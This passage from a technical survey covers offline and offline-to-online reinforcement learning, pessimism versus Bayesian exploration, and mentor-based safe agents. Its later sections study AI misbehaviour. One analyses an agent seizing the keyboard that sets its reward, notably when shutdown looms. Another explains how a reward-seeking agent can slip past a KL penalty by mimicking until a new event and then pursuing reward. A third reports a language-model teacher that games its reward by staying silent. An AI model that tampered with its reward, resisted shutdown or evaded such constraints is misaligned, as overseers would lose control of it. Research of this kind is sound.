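An agent that follows the max-min rule compares the worst cases and stays, although a trial would lower its return by at most 0.5. A *Bayesian* agent gives each hypothesis a probability, updates the probabilities as it observes results, and maximizes its average return. At even odds it tries the option, as it would whenever it thought the chance of the higher payoff was above 1 in 11. If the agent could not change its plan afterwards, the option would be worth 10 on average, the same as staying, so the whole advantage of 2.25 comes from being able to go back.

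Noisy results make trials longer, so an unsuccessful trial loses more reward. If the agent needed five steps to tell the two payoffs apart, an unsuccessful trial would leave it with 7.95, and the Bayesian agent would need at least a 29 percent chance of success to run the trial. If the trial could not be undone, for example because the new setting ruined the catalyst, only the first two plans would remain. An agent that could ask a mentor what the option earns would not need a trial.

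Now suppose there are two unknown options, and the agent knows that one of them earns 1.5 per step and the other earns 0. If the first one it tries earns 1.5, the agent keeps it, for a return of 15. If the first one earns 0, the agent switches to the other, for a return of 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. Since even the worse outcome beats the 10 from staying with the familiar option, an agent that maximizes its worst-case return will leave. A learner with a frozen step-by-step penalty stays, because each unknown option taken separately could earn 0.

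With one unknown option, the max-min agent stays with the familiar way because that way is best under one of its hypotheses. With two, every hypothesis includes something better, which the agent can find in at most two steps, so it leaves. This second result depends on the agent ruling out that both options earn 0. If the agent thinks this is possible, trying both and returning is worth only 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 in that case, so it stays. Robust decision processes that let errors at different state-action pairs occur in any combination always include this hypothesis. A Bayesian agent that gave it a probability of 1 percent would still expect about 14.2 from trying the options, so it would leave.

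Trying an unfamiliar option is different from making large changes to the world. For example, in the plant that cools its reactors with groundwater, an agent that tried recirculating the water might stop draining the aquifer.

### Learning without planning to learn

Updating the uncertainty estimate is not enough to make an agent explore. In the earlier example, arm A has 400 trials and an average of 0.50, and arm B has 4 trials and an average of 0.80. The lower-confidence-bound rule scores them 0.45 and 0.30 and picks A. Suppose the rule now runs online and adds each new result to its data. After another 1,200 pulls of A with the same average, A's score rises to 0.475 because the agent is more certain about it, while B's stays at 0.30 because the agent has collected no new data on B.

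Sentenac and colleagues analyze a version of this rule in which a lower bound, once reached, never falls, so a run of bad luck on A would not send the agent to B either. They measure each rule's shortfall against both the best arm and the policy that produced the data. The second comparison matters to anyone replacing a system that already works. The optimistic rule does badly on it at first because it starts with the arms that have the least data.

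Their own algorithm starts close to the pessimistic rule and moves toward the optimistic one as it makes more choices. They prove that it does nearly as well as the better of the two rules at any point, without being given the length of the run in advance. The result covers only bandit problems, where a bad choice lowers only one reward and has no effect on the next state.

### Hidden information about which world it is

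Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, extend the Bayesian argument to decisions in sequence. They start with a prior probability for each possible environment $\mathcal{M}$, and the dataset $D$ turns these into posterior probabilities:

$$P(\mathcal{M}\mid D) \propto P(\mathcal{M})\,P(D\mid\mathcal{M}).$$

Environments that agree on everything in the log but differ elsewhere have the same relative probabilities in the posterior as in the prior. The objective is the average return over this posterior, which equals the expected return of an agent placed, at the start of each run, in an environment drawn from the posterior without being told which one.

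A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a problem in which the agent can't see everything that determines the results of its actions. Ghosh and colleagues call theirs the *epistemic POMDP* because the partial observability comes from the agent's lack of data. The agent may see all the plant's relevant readings and still not know which of several possible plants it is running.

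In such a problem, the agent's observations since deployment are evidence about which environment it is in. Ghosh and colleagues represent this evidence by giving each environment a weight, equal to its current probability divided by its probability at the start of deployment. Suppose an untried setting gives a high-output hour 80 percent of the time in one environment and 20 percent of the time in another, and the two are equally likely at first. After one high-output hour, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so the weights are 1.6 and 0.4. After a second high-output hour, the first environment has a probability of 0.94.

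They prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the weights that represent the agent's beliefs. Such a policy changes how it acts in a given state only if new results have changed those beliefs. They also prove that a policy based on the state alone can fall far short of the best adaptive policy, however cautious it is.

One of their examples is a room with four doors, of which one is unlocked. An image shows which one, but the agent sometimes misreads it. Suppose the agent gives the doors probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. A fixed policy that always picks the most likely door gets out 40 percent of the time, and otherwise pushes at the same locked door until the run ends. A policy that picks a door at random each time needs four attempts on average. A policy that remembers which doors were locked and tries the rest from most to least likely needs two on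 average. Caution doesn't help, because the agent can't know in advance which door to avoid.

In their other example, the data come mostly from trips on a city's main roads, with a few trips down side streets that reached the destination faster. An agent trained without a penalty takes a side street whatever the traffic, while a pessimistic one stays on the main roads. The best adaptive policy starts down a side street and turns back if it finds heavy traffic.

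Computing the full posterior over environments is impractical, so the APE-V algorithm trains several Q-networks, each representing one possible environment. It also trains the policy for many different weightings of the networks. After deployment, it lowers the weight of any network whose predictions don't match the rewards and states that follow. On the door task, APE-V often succeeded even when only one of its networks had classified the image correctly. A pessimistic policy trained on the same kind of group did much worse in that case, because a single mistaken network could make it avoid the right door.

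The advantage was smaller elsewhere. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V reached the exit of unseen mazes 79 percent of the time, against 75 percent for a conservative version. With 200 training mazes, the figures were 31 and 23 percent. On D4RL, APE-V scored 90.3 on the walker's medium data, against 87.9 for a pessimistic method built on the same kind of networks, but it scored slightly lower than that method on the hopper's medium-replay data. Ghosh and colleagues call the D4RL gains relatively minor and suggest that the datasets rarely leave several distinct hypotheses to choose between. Likewise, they would not expect an adaptive agent in the city to do any better than the cautious one if no recorded trip had used a side street.

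### NEUBAY: dropping the penalty

NEUBAY, the algorithm introduced in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, applies the Bayesian objective to learned world models and does not penalize uncertainty. The paper first tests the idea on a bandit with two arms and 100 pulls per run. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The dataset contains only pulls of that arm, so it gives no information about the second.

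The reward models in an ensemble made similar predictions for the first arm, and their disagreement about the second was about ten times as large. With a big enough penalty on that disagreement, the agent chose the first arm on every pull, regardless of the second arm's payoff rate. The agent without a penalty tried the second arm for a while and then settled on whichever looked better. Its return was slightly lower than the penalized agent's when the second arm was worse, and much higher when the second arm was better. If every payoff rate for the second arm were equally likely, an agent that always knew the better arm would average 0.625 per pull, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always chose the first. An agent that tries the second arm briefly before settling recovers part of that difference.

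Removing the penalty in larger problems brings back overestimated values, which NEUBAY controls by simulating much longer runs. The value estimate for a state is the discounted sum of the simulated rewards over $H$ steps plus $\gamma^H$ times the network's prediction of all later rewards. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the prediction has a weight of 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. An inflated prediction at the end of a long run therefore has little effect on the estimate, while the edge-of-reach errors found with MOPO's short runs could feed back almost undiminished.

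The world model's errors can grow more over longer simulated runs. NEUBAY uses 100 models and limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. It also ends a run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. MOReL's detector works similarly, but NEUBAY then uses the learner's own estimate of the value of what comes next instead of a penalty. Its longer runs typically lasted 64 to 512 steps. When a stricter limit ended runs at the 90th percentile of uncertainty in the recorded steps, scores on 16 datasets fell to nearly zero because the value estimates were far too high.

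Each simulated run uses one model from start to finish, and the policy has a memory of the whole run, so it can learn to work out which model it is in, as the agent in the epistemic POMDP must. But NEUBAY stops the simulated runs where the models disagree strongly, so the policy gets little practice in situations unlike anything in its data.

The paper tests NEUBAY on 33 datasets, and its results varied widely with the type of dataset. It beat the previous best average score on seven of them, three by a statistically significant margin. On the walker's medium data, for example, it scored 106.4, and the previous best was 95.5. Its average over the D4RL running and hopping robots was 80.1, a little below the best conservative method's 83.6.

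| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Conservative methods did best when the data came from a reasonably good, consistent policy. On NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower data for the same robots, the best conservative method averaged 73.3 and NEUBAY 64.7. The largest gap was in the mazes with a four-legged robot, where the corresponding averages were 64.9 and 28.8. Adding an uncertainty penalty raised NEUBAY's score on the hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8, but a heavy penalty made results significantly worse on six of eight low-quality datasets. In the mazes, even the smallest penalty tested cut the average on four tasks from 43.2 to 5.0.

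These scores don't measure how much the agents gained from testing unfamiliar actions after deployment, but one comparison in the paper gives some indication. A version of NEUBAY without memory can't use what happened earlier in a run, yet it averaged 75.8 on the D4RL robots, compared with 80.1 for the full method, and did slightly better than the full method on NeoRL. On these robots, most of NEUBAY's performance evidently came from learning in long simulated runs. Memory mattered much more on the four maze tasks, where the version without it averaged 1.3. As with MOPO, two settings were chosen for each dataset by testing agents in the real simulator.

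### Exploring only inside the model

An agent can also be adventurous during training and cautious after deployment. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces ORPO, a method that trains two policies in the same learned model. The first receives a bonus for uncertainty and produces simulated steps far from the data. ORPO then replaces the bonus on those steps with MOPO's penalty and uses them to train the second policy, which the user deploys.

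In a small example from the paper, the agent starts in a diagonal band across a square and earns more as it moves toward the upper right corner. The data cover only the band. MOPO's policy never learned to reach the corner, where the uncertainty was greatest, but ORPO's did. Both methods used the same penalties, so the penalized objective does not explain why MOPO's agent stayed in the band. Its cautious simulated runs had probably visited the corner too rarely for it to learn that the reward there outweighed the penalty. Some of the avoidance that researchers see in pessimistic agents may likewise come from how the agents search for a policy, and a better search would remove it without making them less averse to uncertainty.

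On D4RL, ORPO improved on the penalized baseline by about 30 percent overall. On the walker's medium data, for instance, it scored 55.5, compared with 16.8 for MOPO. It did poorly on the hopper, scoring 30.4 on medium data and 9.2 on random data. Simulated exploration does not change the penalty, because a model can't produce evidence about the real environment that was missing from the logged data.

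### Policies meant to keep learning

In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a position paper with no new experiments, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that offline training should prepare an agent to keep learning after deployment. They call for an *adaptive policy prior*, a starting policy that can still improve through experience. Such a policy needs to remember what has happened since deployment, keep some probability on uncertain actions, and revise its choices when a trial goes badly.

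Advocates of Bayesian and adaptive learners object to strong pessimism mainly because its effects last. Classical methods give actions outside the data a probability near zero, and an agent that almost never takes an action almost never learns whether it was good. If a plant controller raises the feed above its usual range once in 10,000 hours, it will take more than a year, on average, to observe the result for the first time. At once in 100 hours, it would take about four days. Further online training does not automatically solve this, because the agent collects new data with the policy it already has.

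Ni and colleagues write that, as in the first example above, a Bayesian policy explores when the expected benefit of resolving its uncertainty exceeds the expected loss from the action. Such a policy can be very cautious. If a trial could destroy the reactor, the expected loss would outweigh the benefit of almost any information. Ni and colleagues accept that moderate conservatism may still be necessary, partly to prevent overestimated values, and that adaptive policies can also be risk-averse.

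They also discuss the view that offline training should only provide a stable starting point and leave adaptation to online learning. They find this reasonable when online experience is plentiful, but not when it is scarce or expensive. Their proposal is largely untested, because most benchmarks run a trained agent in one fixed environment and do not measure whether it improves. They suggest scoring agents over several consecutive runs, in environments that sometimes differ from the one that produced the data. They add that there are still few theorems about policies that discover good actions missing from the data.

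### What happens when a cautious agent resumes learning

Fine-tuning is the usual way to let a pessimistic agent move beyond its offline data. After offline training, the agent acts in the real environment and trains on the new data as well. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that an agent trained with conservative Q-learning can lose the good behavior it learned offline soon after fine-tuning begins, rather than moving gradually away from its data as one might expect. They call this "unlearning."

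An agent trained conservatively can get worse when fine-tuning starts because its value estimates are too low everywhere. Suppose that in some state the trained policy chooses an action worth 90, but conservative training has pushed the estimate down to 40. Another action is worth 60. When the agent tries the second action, the new data raise its estimate toward 60. Once that estimate passes 40, the policy switches to the worse action. It switches back only after new data have corrected the first estimate too. Nakamoto and colleagues observed this pattern in a task where a robot arm picks up an object using camera images. The success rate fell when fine-tuning started and recovered as the Q-values rose to a realistic scale.

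An agent that undervalues its familiar options has reason to leave them, just as an agent in MOReL's model seeks out HALT if the familiar states are worse. The same low estimates that keep the agent near its data during offline training can lead it away from that data once new results arrive.

Cal-QL, the method in the paper, sets a lower limit on the estimates. For each recorded state, it calculates from the log the return that the behavior policy went on to earn, and it stops lowering the values of the policy's actions once they reach that level. If the operators averaged 70 from the state in the example, the first setting's estimate would stop falling at about 70, and the setting worth 60 would not look better. A setting worth 80 still could look better, so the limit reduces the loss to at most 20 but doesn't eliminate it. The change takes one line of code. Cal-QL outperformed the other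 methods on 9 of the 11 tasks in the paper.

Nakamoto and colleagues also tested three other offline methods on the robot arm task, including implicit Q-learning and TD3+BC. These did not unlearn, but they improved slowly. Earlier work had found that methods with better offline results often did worse in fine-tuning. Agents that began with random networks and kept the old data for training sometimes learned faster than either kind of pretrained agent, although they first performed badly in the real environment.

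WSRL, a later method, discards the offline data after pretraining. Before any updates, it runs the pretrained policy for a while to collect new data, so that the first updates do not erase what the policy learned offline. RLPD instead starts from randomly initialized networks and draws half of each training batch from the offline data.

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, tested when each approach works, using 21 datasets and three ways of pretraining. Their rule is to stay close to whichever has the higher return, the pretrained policy or the dataset on average. Methods that preserved the policy won in 24 of the 32 settings where the pretrained policy was better, and methods built around the data won in two. Where the data were better, methods built around the data won in 19 of 23 settings and methods that preserved the policy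 won in one. The remaining comparisons were about even.

Some methods keep the conservative penalty during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues point out that if the agent trains only on data collected since deployment, the penalty falls on whatever is missing from those data. A controller could then drift a little further from the operators' practice each month, because its recent behavior would count as familiar each time. The penalty would slow this drift but would not tie the controller to the original log.

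### Optimists on changed tasks, pessimists on unchanged ones

An agent's initial caution can matter long after fine-tuning begins. Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained a range of policies on each dataset, from ones that sought the highest return predicted by the model to ones that kept the model's uncertainty low. Before seeing the online task, they picked the most optimistic and the most pessimistic policies, then trained each for another 100,000 steps.

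Some agents continued on the task that produced the data. Others faced a changed version, with stronger gravity (11.5 instead of 9.8), 20 percent more friction, added noise, a smaller reward for moving forward and a larger penalty for effort.

| Dataset | Same task: optimistic | Same task: pessimistic | Changed task: optimistic | Changed task: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, random | 48.4 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 12.8 |
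| Halfcheetah, medium-replay | 56.2 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Hopper, random | 45.7 | 100.6 | 74.2 | 31.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 78.6 | 102.2 | 86.5 | 37.7 |
| Average | 57.2 | 86.2 | 68.2 | 33.8 |

The pessimistic policy did better on all four unchanged tasks, and the optimistic one did better on all four changed tasks, though by only 1.5 points on one of them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that optimistic policies explore beyond the data while pessimistic ones stay where the model's estimated uncertainty is low. Under heavier gravity, those estimates are wrong, because a stride the model predicted accurately no longer works as predicted. But the experiment did not measure where the agents went. With three of the four datasets, the optimistic agents also scored higher on the changed task than on the original, although Zhou and colleagues designed the changed task to be harder. This suggests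 that results vary considerably between training runs, and the comparison used only one optimistic and one pessimistic policy per dataset.

Zhou and colleagues' method, HiP3, keeps a pool of policies with different degrees of caution, because a user may not know whether the task will change. It tries each policy once on the new task and keeps the best five. At every later step, it chooses among the five according to the current state, adding a bonus for those it has less experience with, and fine-tunes the one it picks. Over 12 datasets, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on the unchanged tasks and 77.3 on the changed ones, while Cal-QL averaged 65.7 and 44.3. An agent that learned online from scratch averaged 71.9 and 59.4, so on the changed tasks, starting from Cal-QL's offline policy was worse on average than starting with no policy. On unchanged tasks, however, Cal-QL was far ahead of that agent when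 its data included expert runs.

HiP3's performance also dropped at the start of fine-tuning. In 24 runs on the halfcheetah and hopper tasks, it took a median of 12,000 steps to return to its original level, and the slowest run took 38,000. A plant controlled at one step per hour would need more than a year to recover at the median and over four years at the slowest. Zhou and colleagues suggest keeping the offline policy available as a fallback during this period, or delaying aggressive updates.

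## Idealized pessimists in unrestricted environments

A cautious agent can learn about the options it avoids if someone else tries them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that at each step either acts or hands control to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent is theoretical and has unlimited computing power. It faces a harder problem than offline methods do, because those methods generally assume that the current readings contain everything that matters for what happens next. Cohen and Hutter assume that the environment can depend on the entire past and never resets, so the agent may never meet the same situation twice, and an action that was safe last year may not be safe today.

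### The worst case over whole worlds

The agent starts with a set of world-models, which can include every model that a computer program can represent. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from the full history of the run. The agent gives each model a starting weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

A number β between 0 and 1 sets the degree of pessimism. At each step, the agent goes through the models from most to least probable and keeps them until their combined weight exceeds β. It rates each policy by the lowest return that any model in this group predicts, and follows the policy with the highest rating:

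$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the group and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The table shows the returns that four models of the plant predict for two policies.

| World-model | Weight | Usual settings | Run hotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat helps a lot | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
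| Heat helps a little | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Heat wears out the catalyst | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Heat destroys the reactor | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

With β at 0.8, the group contains only the two models in which heat helps, since their weights add up to 0.85. Running hotter has a worst case of 0.60, so the agent does it. With β at 0.9, the group also includes the model with the worn catalyst. The worst case for running hotter falls to 0.20, and the agent keeps the usual settings. Weights make no difference within the group, so a model with a weight of 0.10 can determine the agent's choice even when another has a weight of 0.60. An agent that averaged over all four models would expect 0.59 from running hotter and would choose it.

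An idealized pessimist follows the max-min rule from economics, with the most probable models as the set of distributions. Each model describes the whole course of events, so the rule avoids the double counting that step-by-step penalties cause.

### Why a pessimist needs a mentor

With β at 0.9, the agent never tests the hotter settings. All four models make the same predictions for the usual settings, so ordinary operation never changes their relative weights. A new agent with a broad set of models may be worse off, because for every action, at least one plausible model may predict disaster.

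Exploration would supply the missing evidence, but an environment can contain traps, actions that do irreversible damage. Cohen and Hutter point out that no learner can guarantee small losses in every such environment. They also cite a proof that an agent guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every environment can't behave safely.

The agent therefore learns from the mentor's experience. Besides its world-models, it keeps a weighted set of models of the mentor's policy. At each step it samples one world-model and one mentor-model according to their weights and calculates the return the mentor would get in that world. It defers to the mentor if this return exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case return is zero.

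Suppose the sampled figure is 0.70, the agent's worst case is 0.50, and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The agent then defers to the mentor 10 percent of the time. If the mentor runs the plant hotter and nothing breaks, the models that predicted damage lose weight, and the agent may begin to do the same itself.

### What the agent is guaranteed to do

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least about as much as the mentor's would, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. They don't estimate how long either takes. The comparison with the mentor also starts from whatever situation the agent has reached, so if an early mistake by the agent permanently halved the plant's output, the agent would only have to match what the mentor could earn with the damaged plant. The agent may also never stop deferring. If the probability of deferring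 at step $t$ were $1/t$, the agent would defer about 14 times on average in the first million steps, and the expected total would grow without limit.

Cohen and Hutter summarize their main safety result as "pessimists respect precedent." They define an *event* as any condition that depends on the history so far and the agent's current action, such as setting the highest load on record. If a program can recognize an event within certain limits on time and memory, and β is high enough, the agent will very probably never cause that event unless the mentor has already done so. The designers don't have to define the event or even think of it.

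The proof compares the true world-model with a hypothetical twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, observations cannot distinguish the two, so the twin keeps a fixed fraction of the true model's weight. If β is high enough, the group always includes the twin, and any plan that triggers the event immediately has a worst-case return of zero. The agent chooses another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case return of zero, defers to the mentor. The event therefore has no value to the agent, even as a means to later reward.

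The probability that the agent respects the precedent for its whole life is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the truth's starting weight and $c_E$ is the twin's weight as a fraction of it. Suppose both are one in a thousand. A guarantee of 99 percent then requires a $1-\beta$ of one in a hundred million, so the agent must plan for nearly everything it considers possible. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a period in which the mentor takes every action, which would usually raise the truth's weight. If it reached one half, $1-\beta$ could be 500 times larger.

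These results require that the true environment be among the agent's world-models and the mentor's true policy among its mentor-models. Real rewards must also stay above some positive floor, because some new events are unavoidable. Suppose the plant reaches its millionth hour, and in one twin that hour ends all reward. Every plan is worth zero under that twin, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent defers to the mentor. The mentor acts and the plant earns a positive reward, which rules out the twin. If the reward could be zero, the twin might not be ruled out and the agent might keep deferring.

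### Precedent is different from leaving things alone

The theorem limits novelty but doesn't limit the size of an effect. If the mentor has always pumped groundwater, the agent may drain the aquifer, as an offline controller that copies its operators would.

The theorem applies to gradual change under some descriptions. Pumping the millionth cubic meter is also an event, and the agent will avoid being the first to cause it if β is high enough. But for any given β, the agent avoids only the milestones whose twins have enough weight. If simpler models start with more weight, the agent can stop at a round number but not at a less simple one, regardless of the aquifer's condition.

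The guarantee also covers only the action that immediately triggers an event. In a forum post, Cohen (as michaelcohen, 2020) points out that taking an action that will probably cause the event later is itself an event. But a program may need much more computation to recognize it, since it would have to predict the consequences. If the designers set tight limits on computation, the agent could take nearly every step toward emptying the aquifer and avoid only the final one.

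The mentor can set new precedents, and the agent may then follow them much more often than the mentor did. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. The agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. An observer of the choices will eventually become 99 percent certain that the coin is biased, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice.

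The precedent theorem still applies to this example. If β is high enough to cover the observer's change of mind, the mentor will probably make the flip that takes the observer past 99 percent, but only after the agent's choices have brought the observer close. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, as β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action the mentor would never take, as long as a program can recognize such actions within the limits. The agent takes only actions the mentor might take, but in different proportions, much as a pessimistic offline agent can with recorded actions.

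### Is the agent worth having?

An agent trained only to copy the mentor would also match the mentor and ask for help less and less. In an informal discussion, Cohen and Hutter reply that the pessimistic agent could do much better than some mentors. They suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real given what those people have observed. An agent with β at 0.99 should exploit many such patterns. But the example above required a β of 0.99999999 to guarantee that the agent would respect one precedent, and few useful patterns are that certain. In the forum post, michaelcohen concedes that an agent pessimistic enough for us to be confident it is safe may not be very useful.

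Rohin Shah, in a reply to the post, compares the method with *impact measures*, which penalize an agent for having large effects on its surroundings. Shah doubts that any method that ignores what people value can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful. Unlike the post's method, an impact measure could discourage an agent from draining the aquifer even if the mentor had always pumped.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss an agent that might seize control of its own reward. Suppose people in an office type in the agent's reward. One world-model predicts that reward depends on how satisfied those people are, and another that it depends only on which keys someone presses. The second model might predict a reward of 1 for seizing the keyboard, and the first only 0.1. If both predict 0.8 for honest work, the worst case is 0.1 for seizing the keyboard and 0.8 for honest work, so the pessimist works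 honestly. A Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard just to find out which model is right. Cohen and Hutter offer this as a motivation for pessimism and say that it isn't conclusive.

The argument depends on which other models are in the group. Suppose one of them predicts that the people will soon shut the agent down, so that honest work earns only 0.05. The pessimistic agent would then seize the keyboard, because the worst case for doing so is 0.1. At the much higher β required by the precedent theorem, the group would also include a twin model in which seizing the keyboard ends all reward, so the agent would not do it.

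Later work keeps the mentor but drops Bayesian inference. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that the Bayesian approach needs a prior that contains the truth and a posterior that a computer can calculate. Their agent assumes instead that an action the mentor took in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. It tries to maximize the chance of never causing a catastrophe. A small average risk is not good enough, because a plant that avoids catastrophe with a probability of 0.9999 each hour, independently of earlier hours, has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 hours.

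Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor or, in the worst case, be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable by ordinary standards, the agent's added risk and its rate of asking both approach zero over long runs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to sequential problems in which actions have permanent effects.

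### Penalizing departure from an imitator

A simpler way to tie an agent to trusted behavior is to train a model to imitate a trusted person, then penalize the agent for departing from the imitator. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability for its actions and the imitator's. Developers of language models have used this penalty widely. Their imitator is a model trained to predict human text, and they use reinforcement learning to adjust a copy of it to earn more reward.

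*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail because the imitator is uncertain. Suppose a trusted operator never opens a relief valve in some situation, but the imitator, with limited evidence, gives opening it a 1 percent chance. The imitator is still good, since the operator's divergence from it is only 0.01. An agent that also opens the valve 1 percent of the time has no divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the operator, who never opens it.

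Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the trusted person and gives more weight to models with shorter programs. If a new event occurs, then for any return $v$ below the maximum, some policy earns more than $v$ while its KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, stays below

$$d + K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big).$$

$K$ of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it, $U$ is the agent's reward rule, and $E$ is the event. The last term multiplies the program length for the target return by $\xi(h)$, the imitator's probability for the history so far. The constant $d$ is small and does not depend on the event or on how long the agent acts afterwards.

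The proof uses the same device as the precedent theorem, but to opposite effect. Every model of the trusted person has a twin that behaves identically until the event and then pursues reward. No observation before the event can distinguish a model from its twin, so the imitator must keep some probability on the twins. A pessimist would guard against such possibilities, but the reward-seeking agent behaves as a twin would, and its penalty depends only on how unlikely the imitator initially considered the twins.

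Suppose the switch takes 30 bits to describe. The imitator then assigns it a probability of about one in a billion, so the penalty is about 30 bits. The agent incurs this penalty once, whether it pursues reward for an hour or for ten years. Averaged over ten years of hourly actions in the plant, the penalty is about 0.0003 bits per action. The agent can also wait for a suitable event before switching, because imitating faithfully until then adds nothing to the penalty.

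Training the imitator on more data makes simple new events rarer, but only very slowly. Reaching a particular hour of operation is a new event, and some hours have very short descriptions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Other measures of distance can work worse than KL divergence. Under a limit on total variation distance, the agent could put all the probability it shifts on actions that maximize its reward, even if the imitator were perfect. These could include actions to which the imitator gives no probability, which a limit on KL divergence would rule out.

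### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward according to how positive another model judged the student's replies to be. An unmodified copy of Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator. The researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence from the imitator over a conversation to 10 or 20 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

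With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its allowance on the first few silences. Later silences used little, because the imitator by then gave them a higher probability. With 10 nats, the agent used the same strategy with moderate success.

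A limit of 10 nats lets the agent behave in a way that is about 22,000 times more likely under its own policy than under the imitator's. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who stays silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." The agent therefore probably stayed within its limit relative to the imitator but not relative to the people the imitator learned from. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the limit, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20.

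Another language model compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time. The experiment supports the claim that simple, unusual behavior incurs little further penalty once it has begun. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing behavior is always simple, and it includes no new event for the agent to wait for. It also shows that inaction can depart from the data, since the silent teacher did less than any human teacher would.

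In a thread about the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the discussion site LessWrong, one commenter raised a different objection, arguing that people can judge a wider range of results than of methods. Someone might rightly reward a cure for malaria even if it took steps that no person would have thought of, and a penalty for unfamiliar behavior would discourage those steps. Another commenter suggested applying the penalty to summaries of the agent's behavior as well as to individual words, so that a strange overall pattern would receive a larger penalty.

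The theorem applies to an agent that seeks reward while staying close to an imitator, and it does not settle whether the imitator alone would be dangerous. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that advanced imitators of humans could cause human extinction and concludes that they fail. Another option is to make the reward estimate cautious. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on such an estimate did better without the KL penalty than with it.

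### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This imitator keeps a set of the most probable models of the demonstrator, the trusted person it imitates. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

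| | Raise the feed | Leave it alone | Vent gas | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 | |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | |
| Ordinary imitator, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

An agent that always vented gas in this example would have a divergence of 3 nats from the ordinary imitator and an infinite divergence from the pessimistic one. As long as the group of models includes the true model of the demonstrator, the pessimistic imitator's probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's. A policy's divergence from the demonstrator is therefore never greater than its divergence from the pessimistic imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do."

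The cost is that the agent sometimes can't act. If the models in the group disagree enough, every action has a low probability or none, and no policy stays within the limit. The agent must then ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the asking probabilities, added up over an unlimited run, have a finite expected total of at most

$$\frac{A}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

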